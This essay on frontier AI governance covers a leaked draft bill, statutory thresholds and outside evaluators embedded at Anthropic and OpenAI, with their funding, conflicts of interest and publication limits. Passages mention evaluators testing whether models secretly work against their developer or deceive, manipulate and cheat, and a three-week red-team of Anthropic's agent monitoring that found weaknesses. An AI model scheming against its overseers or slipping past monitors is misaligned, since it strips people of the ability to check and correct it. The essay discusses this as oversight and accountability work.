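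The draft bill looks more lenient than biased toward particular developers. Its financial test would exempt most newcomers, so the bill would not shut out new competitors, though a company approaching the financial limits might hesitate to cross them. The high standard for blocking a model protects OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. According to Exame, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the bill would let developers write and loosen their own safety criteria.

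Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was more worried that the government would enforce rules against it than that the government couldn't enforce rules against everyone. That seems plausible, given the suspension of Fable 5 and the company's dispute with the Pentagon. On that reading, the draft is less cynical than its critics suggest. Bullock accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. The June framework had a better answer to that problem. It would have required the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards and let developers challenge decisions quickly in court.

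Defenders of legislation can reply that the author of a bill doesn't control what becomes law, because legislators amend it in public and rivals, critics and voters can read every version. The reaction to Anthropic's draft partly supports this. Within days, outsiders found the passages that favored developers, and the company promised to rewrite some of them. Neither private standards nor the government's secret review framework has received similar scrutiny.

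But the scrutiny began only because somebody leaked the text. Cimino says Anthropic had shared it with a small number of congressional offices, and those offices might have built a bill around it before anyone else could object. New York's legislature also passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases that was then dropped in negotiations with the governor. Public debate is a weak check if the important choices have already been made in private. Disclosing developers' drafts when they give them to legislators would be an easy remedy.

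A developer can also challenge an agency's biased decision in court, though this would have been difficult under the classified federal threshold. Courts are less help against a biased statute, because a legislature may favor one kind of company over another if it has a rational basis, and antitrust law generally protects the companies that lobbied for the statute.

### The slowness of statutes

The RAISE Act will take effect more than 18 months after New York's legislature first passed it, and Congress has not passed a law regulating frontier AI. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and declared Astra a Critical cyber risk about five months later, in September. In June, Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on measures such as transparency laws and data collection, partly to keep open the option of a faster response later. He conceded that these measures weren't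 enough.

A statute is also hard to correct. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations for government testing before release. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations, that model would be exempt from testing until Congress acted. Anthropic's draft is rigid in another way, since Hashim notes that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and would also prevent states from filling the gap.

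Laws can avoid this by naming the harms and letting an agency update the measurements. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new act of the European Parliament, and the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department broad power to make rules. This works only if the agency is ready. OpenAI's legislative blueprint, for example, relies on a stronger federal testing center. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the blueprint for presenting a sequence with unstated prerequisites as a list of obligations. A law that required developers to stay below an agency's threshold would have no effect until the agency had hired the people to set it, and Congress would have to decide what applied in the meantime. Congress could make each developer's own published threshold binding until then and allow the agency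 to tighten it, which is close to what Europe already does.

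## Outside evaluators as judges of whether a threshold is met

Until an agency is ready to set thresholds, a developer could keep writing its own and let an independent evaluator decide whether a model has crossed them. At present, OpenAI's leadership and Anthropic's chief executive make that decision about their own products. An independent evaluator, an outside organization that tests models or checks safety practices, would have less reason to interpret a word like "meaningful" in a way that allows a launch. The developer would still choose where the threshold falls, which safeguards follow and when to change the text.

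No frontier developer seems to have let outside evaluators decide whether a threshold is met yet. OpenAI says outside evaluations "supplement" those it carries out under its Preparedness Framework. Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered outsiders access so that they can examine the companies' work and report on it.

### Anthropic's commitment

On 12 September Amodei promised independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, with offices, badges and company laptops, ABC News reported. Altman said OpenAI would follow. People in the industry call them embedded evaluators. They could see how a model behaved during training, who decided to release it and what worried the staff, none of which shows up in a test of the finished product.

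Six days later Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will try to make the models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. It also concedes that nobody has yet set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report what they find.

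The announcement doesn't mention any power to stop a release. Anthropic said it would keep training and releasing models while it worked with evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

METR has already done much of this work without a permanent office, and its exercises have shown that one or two outsiders with inside access can find faults that a large company has missed. In March one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. That exercise also found new weaknesses.

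### What OpenAI has agreed to

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators on 16 November. The table combines OpenAI's plans with the evaluators' announcements. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which the developer rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Time and scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
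| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably also a second test of its monitoring | One training run at first |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessments concern alignment and safeguards. None of the four is meant to determine whether a model has reached High or Critical under the Preparedness Framework, although their findings could be relevant to that question.

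OpenAI's embedded assessments also give outsiders much less access than an employee has, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says of its own contract. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

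Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four well chosen and is glad that OpenAI hired them when nobody forced it to. But he concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise. He adds that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the promise.

### What evaluators may publish

Transluce has published the fullest terms. It controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI sees the text first and can ask it to remove intellectual property and other confidential information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because internal models may be the most capable and outsiders have no other way to examine them. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes over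 access or redactions to the committee.

Apollo is also restricted in what it can publish. For example, if an engineer tells its researchers that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, such as from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also makes the publication of some of the most useful evidence depend on the company's cooperation.

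None of the terms made public so far let an evaluator stop a release, so an evaluator's influence depends on what the board, the public or a regulator does with its report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Rubio-Licht for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that outside testers can't change companies' behavior by themselves. She wants common measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix the problems evaluators find.

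### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies would form a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). If Faculty's evaluators discredited Claude, they would hurt a product that their colleagues at Accenture help clients use.

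*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, appeared on the day of the Accenture announcement. It sets the stricter standard that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition. Anthropic defends the direct payment as a response to the urgency of the work and says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

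METR and Transluce are nonprofits, and neither is taking payment from OpenAI for its current work there. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, though its *Featured Research* says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and let it use them for free. According to CNBC (2026), METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months this year, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

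Some critics still doubt METR's independence. David Sacks and others object to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. An evaluator that favored Anthropic could do more harm at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because judging one developer more harshly than another would make even a neutral threshold unfair. Nobody has shown that METR does this, and its reviews of Anthropic contain substantial criticism.

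Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a broader complaint about the twelve organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum. He traces funding for many of them to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many donors worry about AI catastrophes, and finds the same people on several boards. A METR board member, for instance, was a founding adviser at Transluce. Such links make agreement between METR and Transluce weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected organizations. They don't suggest that either group would judge OpenAI leniently, and donors who fear a catastrophe might even prefer strict judges.

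Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favor, but it is still awkward for a company to independently assess a possible buyer.

There are also very few evaluators. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Two of them and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

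Elon Musk has suggested that developers test one another's models. Rivals have the skills and computers to do this, and they have no wish to be lenient. But the Hydrolevel case shows how a rival can misuse the position of judge. A rival's test results could still be valuable evidence if an independent judge decides whether the model meets the threshold.

### What a developer can do to an evaluator it dislikes

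A nonprofit evaluator that takes no fees, such as Transluce, still depends on the developer for access. OpenAI can reject members of Transluce's team, though Transluce describes this as screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI can also refuse requests for more data. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, which makes an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing.

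A developer can get rid of a critical evaluator by not inviting it back. Transluce's six weeks with OpenAI end in January, and it hopes to begin a larger assessment early in 2027, but the two haven't settled the details. Transluce's staff will probably be writing their first report while OpenAI decides how much access to give them next. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the commercial version of this problem with CNBC, asking whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavorable report. The Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after unwelcome findings. It doesn't propose a right to return, which may matter more to an evaluator that funds its own work.

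### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer also controls the employees evaluators need to talk to. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigators. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply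 that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their public letter described. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports.

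Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. A company may legitimately dismiss people who leak secrets, and an outside evaluator isn't entitled to every document. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about five weeks later.

The effect on other employees may last longer. Balesni said former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Under Apollo's contract, its researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. An employee who wanted to report a problem in confidence would have to trust that the company wouldn't hold it against them. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, with someone outside management to hear disputes, would protect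 both employees and company secrets better than a list of approved names.

### Laws that create outside judges

In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which establishes a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The nonprofit Fathom had proposed in June 2025 that governments license verification organizations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

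Licensing verifiers helps only if the state sets a high standard and readily revokes the licenses of those that fall below it. Suppose a state licenses nine strict verifiers and one careless one. If developers can choose among them, the careless one may get most of the work, and the others will learn that being strict loses them business. Anthropic and OpenAI, which already work with outside evaluators, supported both California laws.

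Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic also backed according to The Decoder, requires annual independent audits from 2028. A yearly audit can show whether a developer followed its own procedures, but it would usually come too late to affect a particular launch. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require embedded evaluators, and Amodei's principles would give regulators the power to act on such evaluators' findings.

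### Lessons from other auditors

Companies have long chosen and paid the accountants who audit them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for services other than the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, and created a board to inspect auditors' work. The ban on selling other services resembles the condition in the Forum's letter that Accenture doesn't seem to meet.

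Unconscious bias may be a bigger problem than outright fraud. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that honest auditors unconsciously interpret ambiguous evidence in a client's favor. If they are right, evaluators will be most biased where a threshold is vaguest, and promising to be impartial will not help much.

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested several remedies. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers changed the rules:

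- They assigned the auditors at random.
- They paid them a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

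Developers could pay into a similar pool, and an agency could assign an evaluator to each new model. Developers could then no longer choose their evaluator or drop one they disliked. Random assignment would work poorly for now, because there are few qualified evaluators and some specialize in one kind of risk. Repeating a sample of the tests would be easier to start, since it needs only a second team and access to the same model.

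Honest auditors in Gujarat could hold factories to pollution limits that the government had set, but even an honest AI evaluator would be checking a model against the developer's own threshold.

### A strict judge with a badly placed threshold

Suppose a developer adopts the hypothetical cyber threshold of one complete attack in ten attempts, but caps attempts at 10 million tokens, a limit under which no model AISI tested could meet the threshold. Its new model completes the attack in six of ten attempts when allowed 100 million tokens.

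Suppose an agency assigns the strictest evaluator available, pays it from a pooled fund and gives it the same access as an employee. The evaluator runs the test 1,000 times, the model never succeeds, and the evaluator must correctly report that the model is below the threshold. A careless evaluator who ran the test ten times would have reached the same verdict. The developer then releases the model to the public, where an attacker can pay for more tokens than the test allowed.

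The strict evaluator could warn about the token limit, but the developer could ignore the warning. If the developer let the evaluator choose the limit, the evaluator would catch the danger but would also be writing part of the threshold.

METR has faced a milder version of this problem. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, could automate AI research. METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A reviewer who asked only whether the model could replace Anthropic's researchers would not have raised this objection.

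METR expected Anthropic to revise the report after the review, so outside criticism can improve a developer's reasoning. But METR couldn't change the threshold, and its verdict didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had when the review came out in May.
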